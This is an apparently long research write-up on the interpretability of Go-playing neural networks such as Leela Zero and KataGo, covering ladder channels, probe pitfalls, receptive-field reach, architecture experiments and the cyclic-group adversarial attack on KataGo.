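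Du takes the early timing as a sign that Leela Zero uses simple heuristics for ladders rather than internal search. That is plausible for the breakers in this dataset, because checking a diagonal for a stone doesn't require simulating the chase. Du did find a few channels whose activations looked like a ladder playing itself out, but they did not causally affect the ladder move. Someone who had only looked at the activations, or fitted a probe to them, could easily have mistaken these channels for lookahead.

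### How much of the mechanism Du could explain

A full account would trace how the stones on the board produce channel 118 and how later layers turn it into a move probability. Du gave up on mapping the whole circuit. With 40 layers of 256 channels each, there are 10,240 layer-channel pairs. The largest circuit mapped at the time was in GPT-2 small, a language model with only 156 comparable parts. Patching each channel across all layers ruled out 13 with an effect below 0.1% and another 91 with an effect between 0.1% and 1%, but that still left 152 channels.

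Du then studied the smaller problem of how channel 118 forms. Repeated path patching identified 154 important layer-channel pairs in layers 0 to 3, covering 89 different channels. Together they gave a recovery of 31.5%, about 40% of what patching channel 118 itself achieves, so they miss most of what goes into the channel. The information passes through a narrow bottleneck, but many small contributions build it up and many later layers use it.

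### What channel 118 represents

Du's most useful control was to move one of the attacker's stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked nearly the same. Since there was no ladder on that board, the channel can't be recording whether a ladder works. Du calls it a "breaker indicator" and warns that it is not a ladder detector, although the post also describes it as recording the network's judgement of the ladder. The control fits "breaker indicator" much better.

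Even "breaker indicator" may be too specific a name for channel 118. Each of Du's pairs compares a board that has a breaker with one that doesn't, so a channel that responded to any defending stone in roughly the right area would pass the test. Du reports no boards where the ladder still works and there is a defending stone just outside its path or an attacking stone on it. Moving the stone one point at a time, as the forum player suggested, would be a good test here too. Until someone does this, the safest description of channel 118 is that it responds to distant stones and that later layers use it when there is a ladder.

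The same problem affects probes. Every board in Du's dataset contains a ladder, so a probe that read only channel 118 might separate failing ladders from working ones almost perfectly. On ordinary boards, it would predict a failing ladder wherever a stone stood in the right place, whether or not anyone could start a ladder towards it. Showing that a probe detects failing ladders requires testing it on boards with a ladder and no breaker, and on boards with a would-be breaker and no ladder.

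Channel 118 also covers only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. A convolution that detects a pattern doesn't automatically detect rotated copies of it, so Leela Zero had to learn the four directions separately. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project with Du, found what appears to be a similar early channel for each of the other three directions.

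This is awkward for a linear probe. Suppose that, for each direction, an early layer has one number for the start of a ladder and another for a breaker. The probe should give a high score when both occur in the same direction and a low score when the ladder runs one way and the breaker lies another way. But a linear probe only adds up weighted activations. For two directions, the scores before the final squashing step must satisfy

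s(ladder 1, breaker 1) + s(ladder 2, breaker 2) = s(ladder 1, breaker 2) + s(ladder 2, breaker 1).

A linear probe can't score both matching cases higher than both mismatched ones. It could therefore fail on a layer that contains all the information needed to judge the ladder, and succeed only after a later layer has combined that information.

### Reading a layer through the policy head

Du also looked at how the move probabilities develop by taking the activations after each block and feeding them straight into the policy head, skipping the remaining blocks. In language models this technique is known as the logit lens. To measure how far each layer's result q is from the final policy p, Du used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

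D = Σ p · log(p / q),

which sums over all moves and is zero when the two policies are identical.

Even at layer 0, the output showed a recognisable board. On Du's two example boards, the strongest moves at layer 10 were already close to those in the final policy. But the outputs stayed noisy, and across 50 random boards from real games they did not come close to the final policy until after layer 30.

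This method does not show when the network first has a piece of information. Channel 118 reflects the breaker by layer 4, but layers before layer 10 have almost no direct effect on the policy head, so the method would probably miss it there. A good move that appears halfway through can also disappear later. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the technique to Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer chess network. The ranking of moves at the early and middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking, and the correct solution to a puzzle often ranked first at an intermediate layer but was then overtaken by another move.

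### Where to look for information about a point

The policy head produces somewhat meaningful output from early layers because Leela Zero usually keeps what it computes about a point at that point and in the same channel. Some channels hold the positions of one player's stones throughout the network. Channel 166 resembles the final policy, and even at layer 0 it is active only at empty points. The network erases a few channels partway through and reuses them for a new role.

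This is convenient for a per-point probe, but Du found three exceptions.

Some channels are shifted down one row. In channel 24, the information about C5 is at C4, and the information about the bottom row is missing. Du traced the shift to passing, a move that has no point on the board. The policy head first combines the 256 channels into two maps. One lines up with the board, and the other is shifted down a row, which frees its top row for information about whether to pass.

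Du tested this account with a prediction based on the weights. Activations in the third row from the bottom also add a little to the score for passing, so the network should be more likely to pass when its most attractive moves are in that row. Du built such a position and three rotated or reflected copies of it. The rules of Go treat all four boards alike, and the network gave corresponding moves nearly the same probabilities on each. But it was two to three times as likely to pass on the original as on the copies.

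The third exception is the forecast of the winner. The value head combines the channels into one map, which holds evidence for the player to move on one checkerboard of points and evidence against that player on another, offset by one column. The same activation therefore counts for the player at one point and against the player at the next. A per-point probe applies the same weights at every point, so it can't decode this pattern correctly.

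Leela Zero isn't the only network that stores information out of line with the board. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the same in the channels of a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each of the 96 channels, they tried all 25 shifts of up to two squares horizontally and vertically, and kept the one that let a linear regression predict the channel best. They also found that earlier probes had put weight on channels that merely correlated with the network's plan. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe.

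A probe that reads only the matching point can therefore underestimate what a Go network represents. If a channel holding liberty counts were shifted down a row, the probe would read the count for the point above. Letting the probe read a 3 by 3 area would fix this, but the probe could then compute more of the answer itself. On the raw board, that area includes all four possible liberties of a single stone away from the edge, so a linear probe could count them without the network. Finding one shift per channel, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, limits the probe's own computation much more.

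### Escaping atari

Ladders involve liberties only in a narrow way, since the running chain always has one or two. Du proposed a more direct test, using positions where playing on the last liberty of a chain in atari saves it by raising its liberties from one to three. Going from one to two would be the ladder situation again. The chain can have any shape, so the network would need a general way to tell which stones belong to it and where its liberties are. Leela Zero misjudges some very large chains, so any method it has is imperfect.

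Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh began to investigate this at Redwood Research. Du describes their work as preliminary and gives no results, and no follow-up seems to have appeared. For Leela Zero, there is still no patching result for atari or liberty counts to compare with the one for ladders.

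## How far information about a group travels through a network

To count the liberties of a long chain, or to check whether a group has a second eye, a network has to combine information from points that may be most of a board apart. A convolutional network can only do this step by step. In 2017 and 2018, before creating KataGo, David Wu tested how much this matters in a set of experiments called GoNN, published under the username lightvector. He trained small networks to predict human moves, tried them on positions where a group's life depends on a distant point, and changed the architecture so that information could travel further. The changes corrected the networks' errors in many of these positions, but most of the changes hardly made the networks stronger.

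### Reach and the width of the board

Each 3 by 3 convolution adds one point of reach in every direction, diagonals included, so a residual block adds two. A 5 by 5 convolution also adds two. For a network with n blocks, the total is

reach = a + 2n + h,

where a is the reach of the first convolution and h is the reach of any convolutions in the policy head. Wu's networks had a 5 by 5 convolution at the start, and a 3 by 3 and another 5 by 5 in the policy head. Their reach was therefore 2 + 2n + 3, or 2n + 5. With five blocks, it is 15 points.

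The receptive field is then a square 31 points wide, extending 15 points in each direction. At the centre of the board, which is 9 points from each edge, it covers every point. A1 is 18 points from the far edges, so much of its receptive field falls outside the board, and the rest covers only 16 × 16 = 256 of the 361 points.

| Network | Blocks | Reach after the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's small network | 5 | 12 |
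| Wu's larger network | 12 | 26 |
| KataGo (2020), start of training | 6 | 14 |
| KataGo (2020), end of training | 20 | 42 |
| Leela Zero, largest version | 40 | 81 |

A reach of 18 is enough to connect any two points, but it doesn't guarantee that the network can follow a chain between them. Suppose a black chain runs up the left edge from A1 to A19 and along the top to T19. Each convolution can move information diagonally, so the direct route from A1 to T19 across the middle of the board takes 18 convolutions. Passing information about an eye at the A1 end from stone to stone takes 35, one more than 17 residual blocks contain. If the information took the direct route, the network would need some other way to detect that both ends belong to the same chain.

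The same arithmetic limits what a probe can find. Suppose a black chain in a Leela Zero position fills the first row from A1 to L1, and its only possible liberty is M1, eleven points from A1. A per-point probe at A1 can't detect whether M1 is empty until after the fifth block, although that information could be available at L1 after the first convolution. When a concept becomes readable only in later layers, it may be more abstract, as Tomlin and colleagues suggested, or the relevant stones may be further apart.

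### A second eye at the far end of a chain

In Wu's clearest test, a group's lower eye is false, so the group has to make another eye to live. An ordinary network suggested the right move when the place for the new eye was nearby, but when Wu moved that place far enough along the group, the network no longer suggested S19, the move that saves the stones. Wu attributed the failure to the network having too few convolutional layers.

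One would expect this if the network works out eyes locally and passes the result along the stones. But very long groups are also rarer in human games, so the network had fewer examples of them to learn from. Wu's architectural changes help to separate the two explanations because they extend the network's reach without adding examples of long groups.

One of these changes was chain pooling. A post on the Computer-go mailing list had described the idea and credited it to a project called GoCNN. A chain-pooling layer takes a channel x and gives every stone the largest value found anywhere in its chain:

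y(p) = max x(q), over all stones q in the same chain as p.

If a channel is 1 at stones next to an eye and 0 at other stones, a single pooling step sets it to 1 along the entire chain. But pooling takes the maximum, so a chain with two eyes gets the same value as a chain with one, and the network has to distinguish the eyes in some other way.

The mailing-list post also proposed a sum, and predicted that pooling would make it easy for a network to compute liberties without receiving them as input. But a plain sum of each stone's empty neighbours would count shared liberties more than once, as in the corner position.

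With a chain-pooling block, Wu's network suggested the saving move no matter how far away it was, as long as the stones were solidly connected. It sometimes succeeded even when the chain had a gap. It also did better in large capturing races, and in endgame positions where filling a neutral point next to a long chain requires a defence far away.

### Why the fix did not win more games

Wu measured how well the networks predicted human moves by their loss in nats, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move actually played. A lower loss is better. Adding a block with 32 chain-pooled channels raised the loss by 0.010, even after 64 million training steps, which means the typical probability given to the move played fell by about 1%. The network with this block won 292 of 600 games against the old one. Two blocks with 64 channels each lowered the loss by only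 0.005 after 10 million steps, and Wu expected further training to shrink the gain. Chain pooling also probably took several times as much computation as an ordinary convolution.

Some invented figures show how a network can overcome a serious weakness and still get a worse loss. Suppose that one position in 1,000 calls for a distant second eye or something similar, and that chain pooling raises the probability of the right move there from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by

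ln(0.50 / 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.004.

If the new block makes the other predictions worse by 0.014 on average, the total loss still rises by 0.010.

The improvement may also be hard to see in game results. Suppose such positions decide 2% of games, and the new network wins all of those and half of the rest. It should win 51% overall, or 306 games out of 600. The standard deviation from chance is about 12 games, so Wu's 292 wins are compatible with a small gain, no change or a moderate loss. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take around 10,000 games.

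Average strength is also a poor guide when an opponent deliberately looks for rare positions, as attackers of KataGo later did with cyclic groups.

### Wider convolutions and whole-board pooling

A dilated convolution also combines nine points, but it leaves gaps between them. With a spacing of 2, the convolution at K10 takes values from points such as M10, K12 and M12. Wu used a spacing of 2 or 3 for 64 of the 192 channels in the first convolution of each block after the first. These blocks could then reach three or four points. The total reach of a 5-block network rose from 15 to

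2 + 2 + 4 × 3 + 3 = 19 with a spacing of 2, or

2 + 2 + 4 × 4 + 3 = 23 with a spacing of 3.

Either is enough to cross the board. Wu guessed that the early layers determine which stones two or three points apart are connected, and that the dilated convolutions then use this to carry information about liberties and eyes in longer jumps.

Wu showed three positions where an ordinary 5-block network failed and a network with dilated convolutions succeeded. In two, the opponent attacks one eye and the group has to make another elsewhere. In the third, the opponent fills a distant liberty in a capturing race. These results make the failures hard to explain by a lack of training examples alone. The loss did not noticeably change, which Wu took as a sign that the network had become slightly less accurate locally but better at using distant information.

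Whole-board pooling, the global pooling that KataGo later used, carries less detailed information but reaches every point at once. The network multiplies each pooled channel's mean and maximum by learned weights and adds the results to other channels, equally at every point. When Wu put this structure into two blocks of a 12-block network, the loss improved by 0.02 after 60 million training steps.

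Late in 2018, Wu measured how much each idea affected playing strength. A 14-block network with both ideas played against networks trained without one of them, with two training runs for each comparison. The table shows the Elo advantage of the network with both.

| Feature missing from the opponent | 100 playouts | 400 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Dilated convolutions | 19 to 24 | 21 to 25 |
| Whole-board pooling | 53 to 72 | 77 to 79 |

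Wu had seen identically trained networks differ by 34 and even 74 Elo, so the gain from dilated convolutions could easily be due to chance. A large gain was also unlikely, because information can already travel about 30 points through 14 blocks. Wu had first thought dilated convolutions would need little extra computation, but they ran noticeably slower on graphics processors. The lightvector notes describe them as "unpromising" for networks of this size, though small networks might still benefit.

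Whole-board pooling adds the same numbers at every point, so it can't by itself mark one group as safe and another as dead. Its larger gain therefore doesn't show that the network judges groups globally. Wu had also introduced pooling in the policy head about two months before trying chain pooling, so that pooling was probably already there when the network missed the distant second eye.

### What the pooled channels contained

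Wu examined the 16 channels that one network had learned to pool in its policy head. Nearly all of them had a recognisable meaning:

- Four reflected the stage of the game, for example by responding near unfinished borders.
- Five responded near the last two moves, in ways that Wu could not fully explain.
- One marked ko fights.
- Four marked places where a move was urgent, such as the area around a weak group.
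- Two marked the areas that the player and the opponent controlled.

In a later network trained only to predict moves, Wu found a channel that forms a rough map of each side's area. In one position, the channel treats a white group in the upper right as dead. This is the closest the GoNN experiments come to finding life-and-death status inside a network. The result is more surprising than a similar finding in KataGo would be, because KataGo is trained on ownership.

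The evidence is only a picture that Wu interpreted by eye. A channel that responds to whichever colour has more stones nearby would often look the same as one that tracks life and death, because dead groups usually have strong opposing stones around them. Telling the two apart would require testing pairs of living and dead groups with almost identical surroundings.

There is better evidence that the network uses the ko channel. After the opponent captures an important ko, the network suggests ko threats, which are moves that demand an answer and so give the player a chance to retake the ko. Some of these threats are too far from the ko for ordinary convolutions to reach easily, so the pooled channels probably carry the information there.

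### Training a network to label ladders

Wu used ladders to separate what an architecture can compute from what it learns by predicting moves. Networks with three or four residual blocks, trained only to label the stones caught in ladders, did well on ladders extending up to about 10 points. This is close to the limit of their reach, since a 5 by 5 convolution followed by four blocks reaches exactly 10 points. Near the limit, a network might give a working ladder a probability of 70%, compared with more than 95% for a shorter one. It had particular trouble with stones near the edge of the six-point-wide diagonal band that affects the ladder.

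To handle longer ladders, Wu designed a special block. It shifts each row of the board one point further than the row above, so that diagonals become columns. Along each column it computes a running average,

m(i) = Σ w(j) · v(j) / Σ w(j), with both sums over the points j up to i,

where the network learns how to compute the values v and the weights w. If empty points get very little weight, a stone's value can travel a long way down the diagonal. Wu adjusted the weights so that the first stones on the path would matter most, and the block repeats the calculation for all four diagonal directions. A ladder-labelling network with this block was fairly accurate well beyond the reach of its convolutions.

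When Wu added the same block to a network that predicted moves, the network did not learn to read ladders. Its loss improved by 0.010 to 0.015, but Wu couldn't tell what it was using the block for. Wu suspected that human games give a network too little reason to learn ladders. Good players mostly start ladders that work and run from ladders that don't, so the network can usually infer whether a ladder works from the moves already played.

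Wu next trained a network of four or five blocks to predict the next move and to identify every group that the opponent could capture through inescapable atari. With a small weight on the capture task, the extra head became very accurate on local captures, including captures at the edge and snapbacks, where a player sacrifices a stone and then recaptures a larger group. It did not learn long ladders nearly as well as a network trained on ladders alone, unless Wu weighted the task so heavily that move prediction suffered. In one test position, the network still played to escape a working ladder.

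Giving the network the ladder's outcome as an input was more effective, and the network then handled most ladders well. But it still made mistakes, such as running from a ladder that the input marked as working. A probe could easily have found the right outcome in this network even when the network played the wrong move. Wu blamed the training games, since professionals rarely get into such positions, and expected self-play to remove these mistakes quickly.

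### What KataGo kept

KataGo learns from self-play, though it still receives ladder information. Wu also kept the 5 by 5 first convolution and whole-board pooling, including in the policy head. The published 2020 design has no chain pooling or dilated convolutions.

Wu repeated about two days of KataGo's training with one part removed at a time to measure how much each part contributed. The full version reached 1,329 Elo. The version without whole-board pooling reached 1,153, and needed about 1.6 times as much training as the full version to reach that rating. Pooling made little difference early in the run and more later.

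Removing the ownership and score predictions lowered the network's rating slightly more, to 1,139. Like the earlier ladder head, the ownership output gives the network an additional task, but it helped far more. Wu's explanation is that the result of a lost game alone doesn't identify which part of the board the network misjudged. If KataGo expects a dead group to live, the ownership error appears at the group's points, so training can correct the mistake more directly.

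This strongly favors representing life and death at each point in KataGo, but information about a group must also be able to reach those points. With six blocks, the convolutions in the first KataGo networks could carry information up to 14 points, and only whole-board pooling could carry it further.

### From convolutions to attention

KataGo's main networks remained convolutional through 2025. On July 29, 2026, the project released its first official version that supported transformer networks, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. In late August it uploaded the first transformers to its main training run and began moving self-play to them. The developers reported in September that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers. By November the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer whose name indicates 11 blocks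 and 768 channels.

A transformer block moves information between points by attention. For point i, it computes

y(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), with a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d),

where the first sum runs over all points j and the one in the denominator over all points m. The network computes three lists of numbers at each point, q, k and v, and d is the length of the lists q and k. The weight a(i, j) is large when q at point i matches k at point j. A stone can therefore receive information from the other end of its chain in one step. Whole-board pooling adds the same result everywhere, but attention can bring different information to different groups. To use it for counting liberties, the network still has to work out which stones belong to the same chain.

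Local patterns seem to be worth computing before the network combines information from across the board, and greater reach may not be the main benefit of transformer blocks. Ju and colleagues, whose ladder comparison favoured a network with transformer blocks, also tried different arrangements of six blocks on a 9 by 9 board. Against a set of older KataGo networks, six residual blocks won 54.6% of games and six transformer blocks won 39.9%. The best arrangement, two residual blocks followed by a transformer block, repeated once, won 60.8%. Four residual blocks between two transformer blocks won only 43.9%.

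Six residual blocks reach 12 points, and crossing a 9 by 9 board takes only 8. The convolutional network could already connect any two points, so longer reach can't explain the improvement. Attention may make it easier to pick out the relevant distant stones. The improvement could also be due to chance, because the gap between 54.6% and 60.8% is only about 44 Elo and Wu had seen similar gaps between identical training runs. But Ju and colleagues found comparable improvements in 19 by 19 Go and in Hex, which makes chance less likely.

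A similar problem arose in chess, where the board is only eight squares wide. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that Leela Chess Zero's convolutional networks had trouble with ideas involving distant squares. The project also turned to transformers.

Ju and colleagues also looked at the attention weights of their full-board Go network. In one example, the weights from a single point concentrated on white stones across the board that would survive to the end of the game. Convolutions would have needed many layers to collect this information. But Ju and colleagues chose the position, the point and the attention head for illustration, so the example doesn't show how consistently the network separates living stones from dead ones.

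There is little direct evidence yet on how KataGo's transformers handle large groups. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreads in complicated fights at nearly the same speed, but it gives no figures and promotes the company's own analysis service. Wu's distant-eye positions would be an easy test. Even if the new networks pass it, they may still fail on other large groups, since a Go engine built on a vision transformer also lost to attacks using cyclic groups.

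## What changes inside KataGo when a group forms a ring

Strong Go engines reliably misjudge a large group that forms a ring. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this weakness to beat KataGo almost every time. They also compared KataGo's activations on boards with a complete ring and on nearly identical boards where the ring had a gap. Two channels in the second half of the network stood out, but it isn't clear whether they cause the mistake or only reflect it.

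### A weak player that beats KataGo

The victim was KataGo's strongest network in 2022, with 40 blocks and 256 channels. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of the victim and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could run the victim's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

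The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, exploiting a technicality of the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while there was still something to play for, and trained a new adversary, which discovered the cyclic attack. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
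|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for the victim without the passing patch. With the patch, KataGo lost 95.7% of its games to the adversary at 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. The adversary plays like a beginner. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu.

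The attack starts with a small group of the adversary's stones, often four in a square, that looks dead. KataGo surrounds these stones, and its own stones join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, for example by capturing some of the surrounding stones, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, goes through one such game in *Game analysis*, on the project's website. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was above 90% by move 9. Until move 189, it could still have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. The adversary won by 83.5 points.

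The outcome of the game depends almost entirely on that one capture. The *Cyclic attack* page of the same website shows ten games at 4,096 visits. The adversary wins eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and loses the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot, including one in which he gave the bot nine extra stones at the start. Without further training, the adversary did much worse against other engines, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those engines may not judge rings any better, since Wu, commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, reported the same misjudgements in all four independently trained engines he had tried. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* suggested that the adversary had memorised sequences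 that work against one victim, and that another engine may avoid the trap just by playing different moves earlier.

KataGo also misjudges some large groups that are not rings. Partway through training, the adversary could beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by ko fights and stones in atari. KataGo often lost the group by filling one of its last two liberties to keep two groups connected. Most of these groups were not rings, and the attack failed when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

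If the doomed group was a single chain, a probe could have read its liberty count perfectly from KataGo's input while the network played the losing move.

### Confident until the capture

For most of a typical game that it loses, KataGo forecasts that it has a better than 99% chance of winning. The forecast then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. Wang and colleagues measured the error as −ln(p), where p is the probability forecast for the actual result. A 99% forecast for the losing side gives an error of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. In games that the adversary won, the average error stayed high until around 40 to 50 moves before the end, when it fell close to the average for KataGo's games against itself. Many of the games that the adversary won continue long after the capture.

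In one game, KataGo's forecast of its chances swung back and forth during a ko fight. It was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

KataGo was searching 4,096 positions per move in that game, so its forecasts combine the network's evaluation with what the search found. A sudden collapse in the forecast may only mean that the search had reached the capture. Finding out how the network responds to a ring requires running it without search on boards where nothing else important changes.

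### Breaking a ring without changing the game

A ring with one stone missing is still a single connected chain, because its stones can connect the other way round. It is therefore possible to break a ring without changing whether the group lives. Wang and colleagues used this in an appendix to build pairs of boards:

| Source of the pair | Difference between the boards | Ring on each board | Status of the group |
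|---|---|---|---|
| constructed by hand | two adjacent stones change colour | complete / broken | dead |
| a human's game against KataGo | one stone changes colour | complete / broken | dead |
| the adversary's game, slightly modified | one stone moves by one point | complete / unfinished | alive |
| control, from the adversary's game | the latest move is at a different point | broken / broken | unchanged |

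In each of the first three pairs, the two boards have the same best moves, every group has the same status and number of liberties, and the score differs by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the complete and broken rings very differently in the two pairs where the group is dead. KataGo's liberty inputs can't explain this difference, because they are the same on both boards, except possibly at the altered stones.

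Wu had already described this contrast in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. He reported that KataGo consistently misjudged surrounding groups that linked back to themselves, but had no trouble with similar groups that didn't. The errors occurred whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside. Wang and colleagues' pairs are a stricter test because almost the entire board stays the same, so the ring, or the way the network handles it, must be responsible for the different evaluations.

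They ran nine versions of the network without search. The versions were spaced about 250 million training steps apart, with the original victim in the middle. The last two, checkpoints 559 and 580, had trained partly on games that started from cyclic positions. Wu had selected these positions and added contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Only about 0.08% of the training games used them.

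### Where retraining changed the activations

Wang and colleagues first compared the nine versions on a single board, the complete ring from the human's game. For each layer, they measured how far a version had moved from the original victim with

D = max |a_version − a_original| / max |a_original|,

where both maxima run over all 92,416 activations in the layer. They divided by the original's largest activation because activations grow through the network, so later layers would otherwise tend to show larger differences.

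Layer 1 is the first convolution, and layers 2 to 41 are the 40 blocks. All the versions were similar up to about layer 11, after which checkpoint 580 gradually diverged from the others. The gap was pronounced from about layer 16, especially at layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues also averaged the differences within each channel before taking the maximum, which gives more weight to changes that extend across the Go board. On this measure, both retrained versions separated from the others after layer 21.

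The number of training steps doesn't explain the gap, because the earliest of the nine versions is as many steps from the original as checkpoint 580, but its activations differed much less. Other changes in training between these versions might still have contributed. Repeating the measurement on an ordinary board would show whether retraining changed these layers mainly for rings or for Go positions in general.

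Wang and colleagues infer that KataGo's misjudgement takes place in later layers, perhaps around layer 21. That is possible, but the comparison shows where retraining changed the activations, and the mistake may begin elsewhere. For example, an early layer might compute a misleading measure of how many liberties a ring has, and retraining might change a later layer so that it no longer uses that measure. The early layer would then hardly change, even though the mistake began there.

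KataGo's convolutions can connect any two points on the board by layer 9, so the board's width doesn't explain the late timing. Following a long ring from stone to stone may take more layers.

### The same two channels

Wang and colleagues then compared individual channels and found that at layer 26, the difference between the original network and checkpoint 580 was concentrated in two or three of the 256. They call the clearest two M4 and K15 (these are channel names, not board points). These channels differed across the entire board, even far from the ring. Layer 25 showed nothing comparable. A few channels in early layers also differed across the board, but all the differences in those layers were small.

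Next, they kept the original network and changed the board. M4 and K15 again stood out when they compared the complete and broken rings from the human's game, and in the pair constructed by hand. The differences were smaller but still visible in the pair where the group is alive. In the control pair, where the ring is broken on both boards, neither stood out.

The same two channels are very unlikely to stand out repeatedly by chance, since there are 32,640 ways to choose two channels from 256. Some channels may vary more than others, but this explanation is less convincing for M4 and K15, because in the control pair the two channels didn't react to a change that left the ring broken.

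The evidence is still limited to four hand-picked pairs from three sources. Wang and colleagues present the channel differences as images, and they didn't train a probe or measure how well M4 and K15 separate complete rings from broken ones on new boards. Someone could now do this without first searching for the right channels, for example by computing an AUC from the average activation of M4 alone on several dozen new pairs. Reporting the AUC separately for living and dead groups would be important.

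### A ring detector or a verdict on the game

M4 and K15 might detect rings, or they might represent something the network infers from the ring, such as that the group is safe or that its owner is winning. The existing comparisons don't settle which, although several details favour the second explanation.

The response is weaker when the group is alive, but a pure ring detector should respond equally strongly whether or not the group inside the ring is in danger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller because the group is safe anyway, so the false impression created by the ring matters less. That explanation would fit a channel that tracks the group's safety.

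But the second board in this pair has an unfinished ring that could still be completed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo treats a ring with one missing stone as complete. If so, even a ring detector would respond similarly to both boards. A living group with a clearly broken ring would be a better comparison.

The effect of retraining is also evidence about whether a channel registers the ring's shape or the group's safety. The ring is still on the board when checkpoint 580 evaluates it, so a channel that only registered the shape would probably change little, while a channel for safety would have to change if the retrained network judged the group more accurately.

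For the same reason, the agreement between the two comparisons is weaker evidence than it appears. Breaking the ring and retraining the network can both make KataGo's evaluation more accurate, so any channel that reflected this evaluation would change in both cases, even if it did not help cause the original mistake.

The board-wide differences also fit this explanation, because global pooling is a natural way to spread a conclusion about the whole position across the board. It would be worth checking whether pooling feeds directly into layer 26. Wang and colleagues also found that the sign of the activations depended on whose turn it was. A channel that tracks how well the player to move is doing should behave this way, but so could one that distinguishes that player's rings from the opponent's.

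The most useful missing control is a pair of boards without rings, where a large group is alive on one and dead on the other, and KataGo judges both correctly. If M4 and K15 changed just as much between these boards, they would be general evaluation channels. If they barely changed, the case for something specific to rings would be much stronger.

### What patching these channels would add

None of these comparisons shows that the network uses M4 or K15. Activation patching could test this. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used it to test the channels in Leela Zero that only looked like lookahead.

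With the pair from the human's game, one could run the complete ring through the original network and overwrite just M4 and K15 at layer 26 with their values from the broken ring. This replaces 722 of the layer's 92,416 activations, or one in 128. If p is the network's forecast that the ring's owner will win, one could compute the recovery score from

V = ln(p / (1 − p))

instead of the log probability of a move. Suppose, for example, that the network gives the ring's owner a 95% chance when the ring is complete and 5% when it is broken. A patch that lowers the first forecast to 50% then has a recovery of 50%.

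The experiment should also test the other direction, by putting values from the complete ring into the broken one. If this made the network overconfident about the broken ring, those values would be enough to reproduce the mistake. A recovery near zero in both directions would suggest that M4 and K15 are a side effect, or that other channels carry the same information.

Even a recovery of 100% wouldn't show that the mistake begins in these channels. If M4 only stored the network's estimate of who is winning, overwriting it would still change the final forecast. KataGo's ownership output would help show what M4 and K15 carry. If the patch changed the forecast of the winner but the ownership output still predicted that the ring would survive, the channels would carry an estimate of who is winning. If the predicted owner of the ring's points changed too, they would carry information about the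 group's status.

Finding the source of the wrong evaluation requires patching earlier layers. Wang and colleagues warn that layer 26 may not be the root cause, because the retrained network begins to differ several layers earlier. The paired boards are well suited to tracing the source because they differ at first by only one or two stones, and the convolutions spread that difference gradually. One could patch different parts of the ring at successive layers and see where the wrong evaluation starts to depend on them. Global pooling would need separate treatment.

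One could also copy M4 and K15 from checkpoint 580 into the original network on the same board. If the original network then evaluated the position better, that would suggest that retraining worked at least partly through these channels. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because retraining also changed the later layers, which may now use these channels differently.

### No follow-up on the activations

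Wang and colleagues recommended layer 26 for further study and as a possible place to intervene to make KataGo more robust. They also said in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* that they planned to study the mechanism behind the failure. No later study seems to have examined M4 and K15, patched them or repeated the comparison on more boards.

The same group studied defences in its next paper on the attack, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). They conclude that state-of-the-art Go agents "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, even after training on many examples. They base this on games that the agents lost, and did not look for the shapes in the activations. Ju and colleagues also tested their networks against the cyclic adversary, but they too measured performance rather than examining activations.

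The conclusion of Tseng and colleagues, taken literally, conflicts with the paired boards. KataGo's evaluation changes sharply when a ring closes, so something inside the network must distinguish a closed ring from an open one. But the network misjudges how the ring affects the group. Wu's explanation is that it counts the same liberties or eyes more than once as information travels around the ring, but the channel comparison doesn't test this.

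Leela Zero would be a good second network to examine, since a human can use the attack against it too. Du had already asked in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* whether a liberty-counting mechanism could explain the attack. Unlike KataGo, Leela Zero receives no liberty counts and has no global pooling. If a few of its channels also changed across the whole board when a ring closed, neither liberty counts in the input nor global pooling could be the reason.

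## Whether networks count liberties and eyes twice around a ring

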